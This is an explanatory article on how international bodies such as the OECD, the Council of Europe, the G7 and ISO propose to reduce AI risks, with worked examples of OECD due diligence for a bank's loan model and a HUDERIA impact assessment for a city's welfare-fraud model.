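# Measures proposed by international bodies to reduce risks from artificial intelligence

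## International bodies that propose AI safeguards, and the force of their texts

Since 2019, governments working through international organisations have published a growing number of texts on reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). These texts describe mitigation measures, which are steps that make such harm less likely or less severe. Some steps fall to the developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. A few, such as concluding a treaty, are open only to governments. Most of the texts are soft law, meaning principles, codes and guidance that states or companies agree to but no court enforces. The practical effect of a proposed measure therefore depends a good deal on who issued it and in what form.

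The most common definition of an AI system comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so it includes both chatbots and programs that rank job applicants. Many newer texts focus on general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks and includes the models behind chatbots. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools and with little human supervision.

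### The bodies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Its Council adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and a scheme through which developers report how they manage risk. That scheme grew out of work by the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies with no founding treaty or permanent staff. In 2023, G7 members agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (the Hiroshima code).

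The United Nations has the widest membership. Its General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and an annual intergovernmental discussion on AI, both limited to non-military uses. Earlier, in 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced the group's only treaty on AI.

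The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, write technical standards for AI through a joint committee. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

Two further arrangements have no founding treaty. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The summits produce declarations, and the Seoul summit also produced a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several governments have also founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks, and have linked them in an international network. The network's members compare testing methods and run joint exercises,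 but they have no power to make rules for companies or for one another.

### What each kind of text obliges

A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that ratify it, and only once it enters into force. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, known as the Framework Convention, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members (eucrim). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry showed signatures by 20 states and the EU, and one ratification. The EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention still needs all three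 ratifications by members. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed. The convention is the only treaty-level text in this field intended to be binding, and it is not yet in force.

Even once in force, the convention would apply to most companies only indirectly. Under the text that the Council of the European Union circulated, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose and declare how it will do so. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database already differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will use its 2024 AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. A company that disregarded the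 convention would therefore be held to account under national or EU law, if at all. Because the convention sets up no court of its own, a state that disregarded it would face questions from the other parties and perhaps negotiations with them.

The OECD's AI text is a Recommendation, which has less force than this. OECD Decisions bind every member that did not abstain, while Recommendations are a political commitment and carry an expectation that governments "will do their best to implement them". A government that neglects the AI Recommendation risks criticism in a periodic review or a poor result on the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD uses to assess countries' progress. The UNESCO recommendation works in a similar way, through reports by member states. UN General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI do not bind states either.

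Codes of conduct address companies directly, which makes them more specific but no more enforceable. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Seoul commitments provide a penalty for a developer that signs and then falls short. The developer may lose reputation for breaking a public promise, and it may face action under ordinary consumer or securities law if it has made false statements to customers or investors.

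A technical standard is also voluntary at first, but it differs in being written so that an outsider can check compliance clause by clause. An accredited certifier can refuse or withdraw a certificate, and a customer can require one in a contract, so a standard can acquire commercial force without any government acting. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not guarantee that a particular model is safe.

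### Scientific assessments

Two widely cited publications fit none of these descriptions because they assess evidence and leave the choice of policy to others. The first is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments at the Bletchley summit requested. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, with a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute and the Mila institute in Quebec. Its advisory panel has nominees from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The nominees give only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and they state that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations".

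IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a news item from a sustainable development institute, said that the report by Bengio and colleagues "recommends layering multiple approaches". Bengio and colleagues wrote that, because each technical safeguard has limits, a combination of them "may be needed to prevent certain harmful outcomes". The difference matters to anyone tracing where a proposal came from. They also describe incident reporting, model testing and company safety policies at length, but say that evidence is lacking on how well such practices reduce risk in real use. The forewords by British and Indian ministers express the views of two governments and do not change the status of the rest of the report.

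The second publication is the annual report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary each year. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This is a descriptive finding, compatible with several different policies. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), but this was his own appeal, not the panel's.

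The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence began work in October 2023. Its task was to make recommendations for the international governance of AI. The proposals in its final report represent a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

### The OECD AI Principles

Most existing proposals start from the principles in the OECD Recommendation of 2019. These began with a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A month after the OECD Council adopted the text, the leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. When the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, its account of the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles.

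There are five principles for everyone who plays an active part in building or running AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which takes in fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

Five recommendations to governments accompany them, covering research funding, access to data and computing, a policy environment that works across borders, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation.

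The text beneath these broad headings already outlines several later measures. Under accountability, organisations should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse an output and answer an inquiry. They should also apply systematic risk management to each phase of a system's lifecycle, which the OECD defines as running from planning and data collection through building, testing, release and monitoring to retirement. Under transparency, people harmed by a system should receive enough information to challenge its output.

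The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the definition includes systems that generate content. In May 2024 it expanded the text to cover deliberate and accidental misuse, as well as uses outside a system's intended purpose. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and it extended the duty to manage risk to suppliers and users.

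The OECD principles have clearly succeeded as a common vocabulary, but they give little specific instruction. Provisions apply "as appropriate" or "consistent with the state of the art", and the text sets no test, deadline or maximum level of risk. Two companies with very different practices could both claim in good faith to follow it. The OECD's own review in 2024 concluded that governments are implementing the Recommendation and that it remains relevant, but this conclusion concerns policy activity rather than harm. The later texts mostly try to supply the missing detail.

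### The range of measures

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists every action in 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025 that would reduce the likelihood or impact of an AI risk, 831 in total. Three rounds of sorting produced four categories and 23 subcategories, which covered all but 16 of these measures.

Operational measures, which govern how an organisation tests, releases and monitors a system, are the largest category, with 295 entries (36%). There are 248 governance measures (30%), such as board oversight and procedures for managing risk, and 171 transparency measures (21%), which let outsiders see and check what an organisation does. Technical measures, meaning engineering safeguards in and around the model itself, are the smallest category, with 101 (12%). The largest subcategory is testing and auditing, with 127 measures, followed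 by risk management with 125. Protections against conflicts of interest account for 8 measures and appear in 3 of the 13 documents.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these shares are a poor guide to importance, and they did not study whether any measure works, so the taxonomy is best read as a record of what people discuss. The counts also depend heavily on the sample. Two government documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British science ministry, contributed 373 of the 831 measures (45%), so the way those two agencies divided up their advice affects the whole distribution. The sample leans towards the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom and towards frontier AI. It omits the OECD Recommendation and the Hiroshima code but includes the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which contributed 26 measures that it describes but does not recommend.

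Saeri and colleagues also found that the documents use the same terms differently. All 13 refer to risk management, but some use the term for identifying and evaluating risks, while others also include company culture or monitoring after release. "Red teaming" covers different methods, carried out by different people against different threats. Two organisations that report the same measure may therefore have done different things.

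### The measures in order of use

An organisation following the international texts would first decide who inside it is responsible for its AI systems. The main text on this step is the OECD's due diligence guidance. Due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and remedies harms linked to its business. The organisation would then carry out an impact assessment, a structured study of whom a system could harm, how badly and how probably, before using the system and repeat it during use. The Council of Europe convention requires its parties to provide for such assessments.

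The developer of a powerful model would also test what the model can do, including dangerous things (capability evaluations), and have people or programs try to make it cause harm (red-teaming). In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to set risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Developers publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. In an audit, someone independent of those who run the system or organisation checks it against stated criteria.

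Developers report publicly on what they have done. Once a system is in use, its operators report AI incidents and AI hazards. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. The OECD proposed a common format for these reports in a policy paper that White & Case's *AI Watch* dates to 28 February 2025. Agreements between states come last because no single organisation can carry them out, and the taxonomy has no category for them. In practice the steps overlap, and a developer may return to testing after a serious incident.

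| Measure | Category in the taxonomy | Main international text | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | Governance | OECD due diligence guidance | Voluntary guidance for companies |
| Impact assessment | Governance | Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Treaty, not yet in force |
| Model testing and risk thresholds | Operational; governance | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (2024) | Voluntary pledges by companies |
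| Audit | Operational | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Voluntary standard, open to certification |
| Public reporting | Transparency | G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Voluntary code for developers |
| Incident reporting | Transparency | OECD paper on a common reporting framework (2025) | Policy paper, no obligation |
| Agreements between states | None | Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024); UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | Treaty, not yet in force; resolution that sets up talks |

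## Assigning responsibility inside a company

The main text on assigning responsibility, the OECD's Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, appeared in February 2026. *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026) reports that all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it. The guidance takes a six-step procedure from the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of government recommendations to companies that dates from 1976, and applies it to AI. Companies follow the procedure voluntarily, and the OECD intends them to carry out the steps at the same time and repeat them.

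### Suppliers, developers and users

The OECD divides companies by what they do. Suppliers provide inputs such as data, labelling work, computing power, chips or capital. Developers design, build, test, release or operate AI systems. Users, usually called deployers, are companies such as hospitals or retailers that apply AI in their own business. A company can belong to several groups, and a user that modifies a model and redeploys it may take on a developer's duties.

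Most of the detailed advice is for developers. The OECD expects them to keep a register of their systems, review test results, consult the people a system could affect and build in safeguards. A cloud provider or data supplier should mainly find out which customers build AI and what they are building, then question those whose work looks high-risk. A company that uses AI should list every use and decide which ones need closer study. It should also ask developers what risks they have found and what they have done about them. Suppliers and users remain responsible for any harm their own operations cause.

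A company's effort should be in proportion to its size, its involvement in the harm and the harm's severity. Small companies have the same basic duty, but the OECD encourages them to share the work through industry initiatives.

| Step | What the company produces | Whom the OECD makes responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed policies | AI policy, written roles, record-keeping system, expectations for business partners | The board for responsible conduct on AI in general; senior management for due diligence; departments for their own part |
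| 2. Identify and assess harms | List of AI systems or uses, risk assessment, ranking with reasons | Not specified |
| 3. Prevent and mitigate | Plan to stop or reduce each harm, improvement plans agreed with partners | Senior staff for harms the company causes or contributes to; someone of unspecified rank for harms linked to partners |
| 4. Track | Monitoring results, periodic reviews or audits | Not specified |
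| 5. Communicate | Public account of risks, actions and results | Not specified |
| 6. Remedy | Complaint channel, redress for the people harmed | Not specified |

The OECD does not require a signature at any step, so each company has to decide who approves what. The obvious mistake is to give the job to someone who cannot stop a project. For Step 3, the OECD says the people responsible should have the means to act, and suggests research, procurement, sales or legal staff, depending on the risk.

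### Setting policy and roles

A hypothetical bank buys a general-purpose model to screen loan applications. Its job titles are invented, but the tasks follow the guidance. The board adopts an AI policy and makes the chief risk officer responsible for due diligence. The head of lending becomes the owner of the loan system, and the procurement department writes the bank's expectations into its contract with the developer.

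The OECD suggests that the policy include thresholds for low, medium and high risk, so that staff know when a system needs a closer check. It also advises companies to set up a channel for staff complaints, a plan for failures and a process for retiring systems safely. Staff evaluations can include targets for responsible conduct, which matter in a bank that otherwise rewards its lending staff only for speed or volume.

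Before release, developers should also have a response plan that specifies who decides in an emergency, how much of the response is automatic and whether the plan is binding. The bank would be wise to write one too, naming the person who can switch off the loan system at short notice.

Even if the bank publishes the policy, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the chief risk officer has real power. A dated record of a launch that the officer delayed or refused would be better evidence. The OECD does not specifically ask companies to publish such records.

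### Finding and ranking harms

Step 2 starts with a broad search for risks and continues with closer study of the most serious ones. A company with many AI systems can use a short questionnaire for each new one and escalate any that show signs of high risk. The loan system would go straight to closer study, because credit scoring for loans is on the OECD's list of high-risk uses, which it drew from other frameworks.

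The bank then reviews the developer's test results and works out how loan officers will use the model's output. It consults consumer groups and people whom lenders have refused, perhaps using one of the established methods for assessing effects on human rights. Suppose it identifies four possible harms:

- the model wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others;
- applicants' financial data leaks;
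- rejected applicants cannot find out why;
- workers who labelled the model's training data suffered psychological harm from violent material.

If the bank cannot deal with all of these at once, it ranks them by severity and likelihood. The guidance divides severity into three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how far it reaches, such as how many people it affects) and irremediability (the extent to which people cannot be restored to their earlier position). The OECD gives no weights or formula for combining these with likelihood.

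The bank would probably rank unequal rejection first, because being refused a mortgage is serious, the system could affect thousands of applicants, and a family that has lost a house to another buyer may never get it back. A data leak may be less likely, but it would also be severe. Even if the bank ranks it lower, the OECD expects the bank to monitor the risk and have a process for responding. Unexplained rejections are almost certain unless the bank acts, though they are easier to correct. Once the bank has dealt with the most significant harms, it moves on to the others.

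Two banks could rank risks differently based on the same facts, and both could defend their rankings. The OECD therefore asks companies for a "credible prioritisation process" with time-bound targets, and encourages them to consult the people affected and publish their criteria. Under the guidelines, a company's first obligation is to obey domestic law, so a bank could not delay complying with a law against discrimination in lending even if it ranked another risk higher.

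### Harm through a business partner

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. It causes a harm if the harm results from its own actions. It contributes to a harm if it plays a substantial part alongside others, or if it helps or encourages someone else to cause one. It is directly linked to a harm if its only connection is through a business partner and the company's own products, services or operations.

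The OECD explains when a seller contributes to harm using the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers. The software can flag negative remarks about the employer, and a buyer that has reportedly paid a fine for union busting uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the software lacked sufficient safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning. The seller would not have contributed if a university had obtained the same software for research and then secretly monitored its own staff, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose suggested a problem.

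In the loan example, the bank causes unfair rejections if it acts on the model's output, even though another company built the model. The developer may also contribute to them, for instance if it promoted the model for credit decisions without adequate safeguards. The bank is only linked to the harm suffered by the data labellers, but that can change over time. In a similar OECD example, a company may come to contribute to the harm if it takes no action and keeps buying data from a supplier that mistreats its labellers.

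A company should stop and prevent harm it causes, and end its part in harm to which it contributes. The bank's Step 3 plan might therefore require it to test the model on past applications, have a loan officer review each rejection, and give applicants the main reasons for the rejection. The bank would also suspend the system if the gap in error rates between groups reached a limit set in the plan. The head of lending could approve the plan, with the chief risk officer's agreement.

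A company's main tool for addressing linked harms is leverage, meaning its ability to influence its partner. The bank can put conditions in the contract, offer a longer contract in return for better labour practices, raise the matter with the developer's senior managers, or approach regulators. It can also act jointly with other banks, within the limits of competition law. A single bank may have little influence over a large AI developer, and it probably has most of that influence before it signs the contract.

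Leaving the supplier is a last resort. The OECD acknowledges that leaving may be impossible because so few companies develop general-purpose AI. In that case the bank should report the situation internally, keep monitoring the developer and reconsider if circumstances change. It may also explain publicly why it stayed.

The OECD suggests that companies with long supply chains focus on "control points", large companies that deal with many others. These may include developers of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which others build). A bank, for example, can check whether a developer does its own due diligence instead of tracing every data-labelling firm itself. This is practical, but the bank then depends on the quality of the developer's checks.

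### Tracking, communicating and remedying

In Step 4, the company checks whether its measures work. The bank would compare error rates between groups of applicants, count how many rejections loan officers overturn, and look for harms it missed in Step 2. The OECD also recommends periodic reviews, by internal staff or a third party, and checks on whether business partners are keeping their promises. It would make sense for someone outside the lending department to approve the results, since that department has an interest in keeping the system running.

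Step 5 covers what the company tells others. The bank should publish its policies, the significant risks it found, how it ranked them, what it did about them and the results. It should also give affected people the information that concerns them in a form they can use. A rejected applicant, for example, would need the reasons for the decision more than a long annual report. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive information, so a bank could announce that it tests for bias but not publish the results, and outsiders would then be unable to judge the system.

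In Step 6, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should try to put people back in the position they would have been in without it. The bank could reassess the unfairly rejected applications and offer loans on the original terms. It could also pay the extra interest of people who had to borrow elsewhere, and change or end the system to prevent a repeat. The bank is only linked to the harm to the data labellers, so the OECD expects it to press the developer to provide a remedy. Remedy is the easiest step to check from outside, because an applicant knows whether the bank answered a complaint and whether the decision changed.

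### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. Its clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex adds controls on matters such as AI policies, data and impact assessment.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibility. Map sets out a system's purpose, components and possible effects, and Measure tracks its risks with metrics. Manage covers setting priorities, assigning resources and planning the response to incidents.

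The OECD has matched both texts to its own steps, with the warning that related provisions are not necessarily equivalent.

| OECD step | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Embed policies | Clauses 4 to 10 in general; controls on AI policies | Govern |
| Identify and assess | Planning and operation; controls on assessing impacts | Govern, Map |
| Prevent and mitigate | Risk treatment; controls on impacts and data | Map, Manage |
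| Track | Operational control, performance evaluation, improvement; controls on monitoring and logging | Measure |
| Communicate | Communication; controls on reporting incidents | Manage |
| Remedy | None listed | None listed |

The clearest difference is the empty last row. The OECD claims that its procedure closes gaps in other frameworks on remedy and the involvement of affected people. The procedure also gives more explicit attention to harm caused by business partners.

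The texts also differ on what counts as a risk. The OECD treats risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment or society. NIST's broader concept covers both good and bad effects of an AI system, and NIST lists accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else among the possible responses. If the bank bought insurance against discrimination claims, it would transfer its financial risk, but the applicants would be no better off.

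ISO/IEC 42001 suits a company whose customers want proof from an outside certifier. The NIST framework suits one that wants a structure for its own risk work and doesn't need a certificate, particularly if its customers or regulators are American. The OECD guidance is better for a company that has suppliers in many countries or could face a complaint under the OECD guidelines. A company could also combine them, for example by running its internal controls under ISO/IEC 42001 and adding the OECD's steps on business partners and remedying harm.

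### Complaints to National Contact Points

Any person or organisation that thinks a company has ignored the OECD guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that promotes the guidelines and hears cases. Fifty-two countries have one. The company must operate in or from the office's country, but the harm can have happened elsewhere.

If a complaint involves several countries, their offices first agree which will lead. The lead office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It then publishes a final statement, often with recommendations, and should later check whether the company has followed them. Some offices also state whether the company observed the guidelines. *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (van der Neut, 2025) points out that the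 offices cannot award damages or force anyone into mediation. A finding can still damage a company's reputation or support a later civil claim.

The route is slow, and its results are mixed. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the offices received 120 cases in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. They closed 56 cases that year, of which they had accepted 30 (54%). They accepted 86% of the closed cases that involved NGOs but only 39% of those from individuals, so a rejected loan applicant would do better to have an organisation bring the complaint. Concluded cases took 29 months on average, against a guideline of 12 to 14. Only a quarter of the cases that went to mediation ended in agreement, down from 73% in 2023.

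Follow-up is weaker still. The offices reported checking on their recommendations in six cases in 2025. They found that the company had carried out all the recommendations in two cases and none in two more, and they reached no conclusion in the other two.

One case has dealt partly with AI. In April 2021, an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about Uber, covering pay, safety and the blocking of drivers' accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. According to the OECD's case database, the office found in its final statement of May 2025 that Uber had not met the guidelines in three areas. One was account deactivation, where the office criticised Uber's transparency, protection against discrimination and complaint procedures, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and alleged racial bias. It recommended clearer information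 and an effective way for drivers to complain.

Van der Neut notes that the office treated decisions made by AI as a human rights matter. But the case came before the AI guidance, so it does not test the six steps as written for AI. The OECD says only that the offices' role in AI cases "may continue to evolve".

In a separate case, Uber faced a much heavier consequence under binding law when the Dutch data protection authority fined it nearly €825 million over automated decisions about drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the investigation. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext, and TaxiPoint reports that it has appealed.

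### The dispute over naming the risks

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that monitors the guidelines, spent two years pressing for a stronger text on AI. It welcomes the six steps and the emphasis on consulting affected people. It mainly objects that the final text does not set out the wide range of harm AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also wanted a direct warning about repressive governments using AI, and a plainer statement of what other standards lack.

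The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) to the OECD made a similar complaint in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the committee wanted recommendations on specific risks, such as labour rights violations, and recognition that collective agreements can help to regulate AI.

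The OECD says it took a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". A fixed list of AI risks could go out of date as knowledge changes, or lead companies to ignore anything missing from it. Abelson and Bijelic add that companies already face many frameworks that define risk management differently, so a common procedure can help them work across countries.

The OECD's guidance on responsible AI discusses psychological harm to data labellers and the water that data centres use, so some critics overstate what it leaves out. In *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco objects that the guidance does not mention data labellers in countries such as the Philippines. The guidance names no such country, and Linis-Dinco is right that it also excludes the mining and manufacture behind AI hardware, which the OECD leaves to separate guidance.

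Even so, OECD Watch has identified a weakness in Step 2. A company can produce an assessment that looks complete but leaves out harms it does not know about or would prefer not to find. The loan bank might study bias and privacy carefully and never ask who labelled the training data. Requiring companies to consider a list of harms, and to give a reason for each one they set aside, would make such omissions visible.

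The OECD could put such a list in the online tool it promised alongside the guidance, since it can update the tool without reopening the agreed text. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a notice from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), gave the launch date as the week of 29 June 2026. OECD Watch has said it will urge the OECD to have the tool cover the leading risks and types of company.

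## Assessing effects on people before a system is used

Identifying harms is one of six steps in the OECD's procedure for companies. The Council of Europe, UNESCO and the EU have each made it a separate exercise, which an organisation carries out before it first uses an AI system. At that point, the organisation can still change the design or drop the project cheaply.

### What the Framework Convention requires

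Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider a system's context, its intended use, and how severe and probable its effects are. They must continue throughout the system's life and include a written record. Where appropriate, they should also consider the views of affected people and include tests before the system is first used. The convention prescribes no particular method, so a state could comply through a general AI law, sector rules or existing law, provided these are broad enough.

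Under Articles 14 and 15, people whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to obtain an effective remedy. Because this is difficult without records, parties must have measures to document systems that could significantly affect human rights. Affected people should receive enough information to contest a decision based substantially on AI, and have a way to complain to a competent authority.

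The convention does not ban any use of AI. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and a party may conclude that it needs neither. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation explicitly rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it does not bind states.

The convention also has large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. It does cover companies that work for a public authority, so if a city's welfare office hired a contractor to run an AI system, the convention would apply to both.

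None of these duties applies yet, because four of the five necessary ratifications were still missing in October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the duties would not start before April 2027.

### HUDERIA, stage by stage

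HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system could harm human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the convention protects. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the original proposal in 2021. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved a methodology less prescriptive than the proposal in February 2025 and a first set of working materials a year later.

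HUDERIA is voluntary for both public bodies and companies. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it as guidance without legal effect, and the working materials as neither best practice nor minimum standards. Completing the assessment does not prove that a state has complied with the convention.

A team with technical and non-technical members first writes down what the system is for, what data it uses, how much people intervene in its decisions and who it could affect. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely but don't necessarily cause it. For a welfare system, these might include past discrimination in the benefits office, unrepresentative training data, and caseworkers who don't understand the system's limits. The team lists the possible effects and gives each an initial rating. If it finds that the system is unlikely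 to have any significant effect, the assessment can end there.

This stage also includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system. The team considers whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. It also asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether the use is incompatible with human rights. These two questions are separate because a system could save enough money to outweigh its risks and still be incompatible with human rights.

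The next step is engagement, in which the team decides whether to consult people outside the organisation. If so, it identifies the groups with the most at stake and the least influence, and considers what its members' backgrounds could lead them to overlook. It then sets an aim, chooses a method and carries out the consultation. The published text leaves all of this to the organisation's discretion.

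**Rating impacts.** For systems that pose significant risks, the team studies how each harm could occur, looks for harms it missed and revises its initial ratings.

The mitigation plan sets out what the organisation will do about each harm and who is responsible. The order of preference is to avoid the harm by changing the system, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and to compensate them only if nothing else works. Where appropriate, the plan also explains how affected people can seek a remedy.

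Under HUDERIA, the team repeats the assessment as circumstances change, until the system is retired. A new version of the model, a change in the law or a new use could each require a review, but there is no fixed interval between reviews.

### How the ratings combine

In HUDERIA, severity has the same three parts as in the OECD guidance: scale, scope and reversibility. HUDERIA also counts how long the effects last as part of scope. Assessors judge probability separately and can use data, expert opinion or both. HUDERIA lets each organisation decide how to combine these four factors, so two cities could follow it correctly and still rate the same system differently.

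The original proposal did include a formula. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, used it to decide how much further scrutiny a system needs:

Risk index = scale + people affected + probability

Scale runs from 1 (minor or moderate) to 4 (catastrophic), and probability from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The score for people affected is 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 above that. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The formula adds the scores instead of multiplying them because the categories are roughly logarithmic. The limits for people affected, for example, rise tenfold each time.

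The team leaves reversibility out of the total and rates it later, with the people affected, from high (they can easily overcome the harm) to very low (the harm may be permanent). Leslie and colleagues proposed setting priorities at that later stage by severity, with probability secondary at most. In the version the Council approved, both severity and probability can guide the order of priorities, so a grave but improbable harm could rank lower.

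The boundaries between the risk levels call for some caution. In one example, Leslie and colleagues classify a serious and likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as high risk, but by their own scores it comes to 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

### Example: a city that flags welfare fraud

Suppose 60,000 people in a city receive welfare benefits. The city wants to buy a model, trained on the results of past investigations, that estimates how likely each of them is to be committing fraud. Under the first design, the city stops payments to anyone with a high score until an investigator has checked their file. The ratings below are invented, but they use the 2021 formula.

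| Possible harm | Scale | People affected | Probability | Total | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags immigrants more often than others | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 (very high) | Low |
| The city stops payments to eligible households | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 (high) | Low |
| People cannot find out why the model flagged them | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 (high) | Medium |
| Personal data leak | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 (low) | Medium |

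The first harm is very likely because investigators used to concentrate on districts with many immigrants, so the training data contain more detected fraud from those districts. The second harm is rated 3 for scale because a household without income can fall behind on rent and lose its home.

Stopped payments and missing explanations have the same total, but they differ in reversibility. The city can send a late explanation, while a family may take years to recover from an eviction. The city should therefore avoid stopping payments instead of planning to compensate people afterwards. If payments continue until a caseworker has established that the person was overpaid, a false flag leads to an unpleasant investigation but no loss of income. The scale falls to 2 and the total to 6, which is moderate. Giving reasons in every notice could reduce the probability of the third harm to 1 and its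 total to 4.

Whether to deploy then depends mainly on the probability of unequal flagging. The city asks the developer to rebalance the training data and test the model on old cases. If the gap between groups almost disappears, the city might lower the probability score from 4 to 2, which would bring the total to 6. A small pilot with regular checks would then be defensible.

If the gap remains, the total stays at 8. Under the 2021 proposal, the team must then examine, with experts and affected people, whether it can reduce the risk enough or should treat it as unacceptable. The score does not automatically forbid use. But the city should not deploy this model, because it has already tried to reduce the risk, and immigrants would still face more unjustified investigations even if caseworkers reviewed each flag and prevented some wrong decisions.

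Other ratings could also change the outcome. If recipients with chronic illnesses showed that a stopped payment could interrupt treatment and cause permanent injury, the second harm would score 4 for scale and 8 in total under the first design. With scale unchanged, the total would also be 8 for a national scheme with more than a million recipients, because the score for people affected would be 2.

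Whatever the totals, the project would end if it had no legal basis, because the team must then stop under the 2021 questionnaire. It would also end if the model found no more fraud than caseworkers do, because the city would then have no benefit to weigh against the risks.

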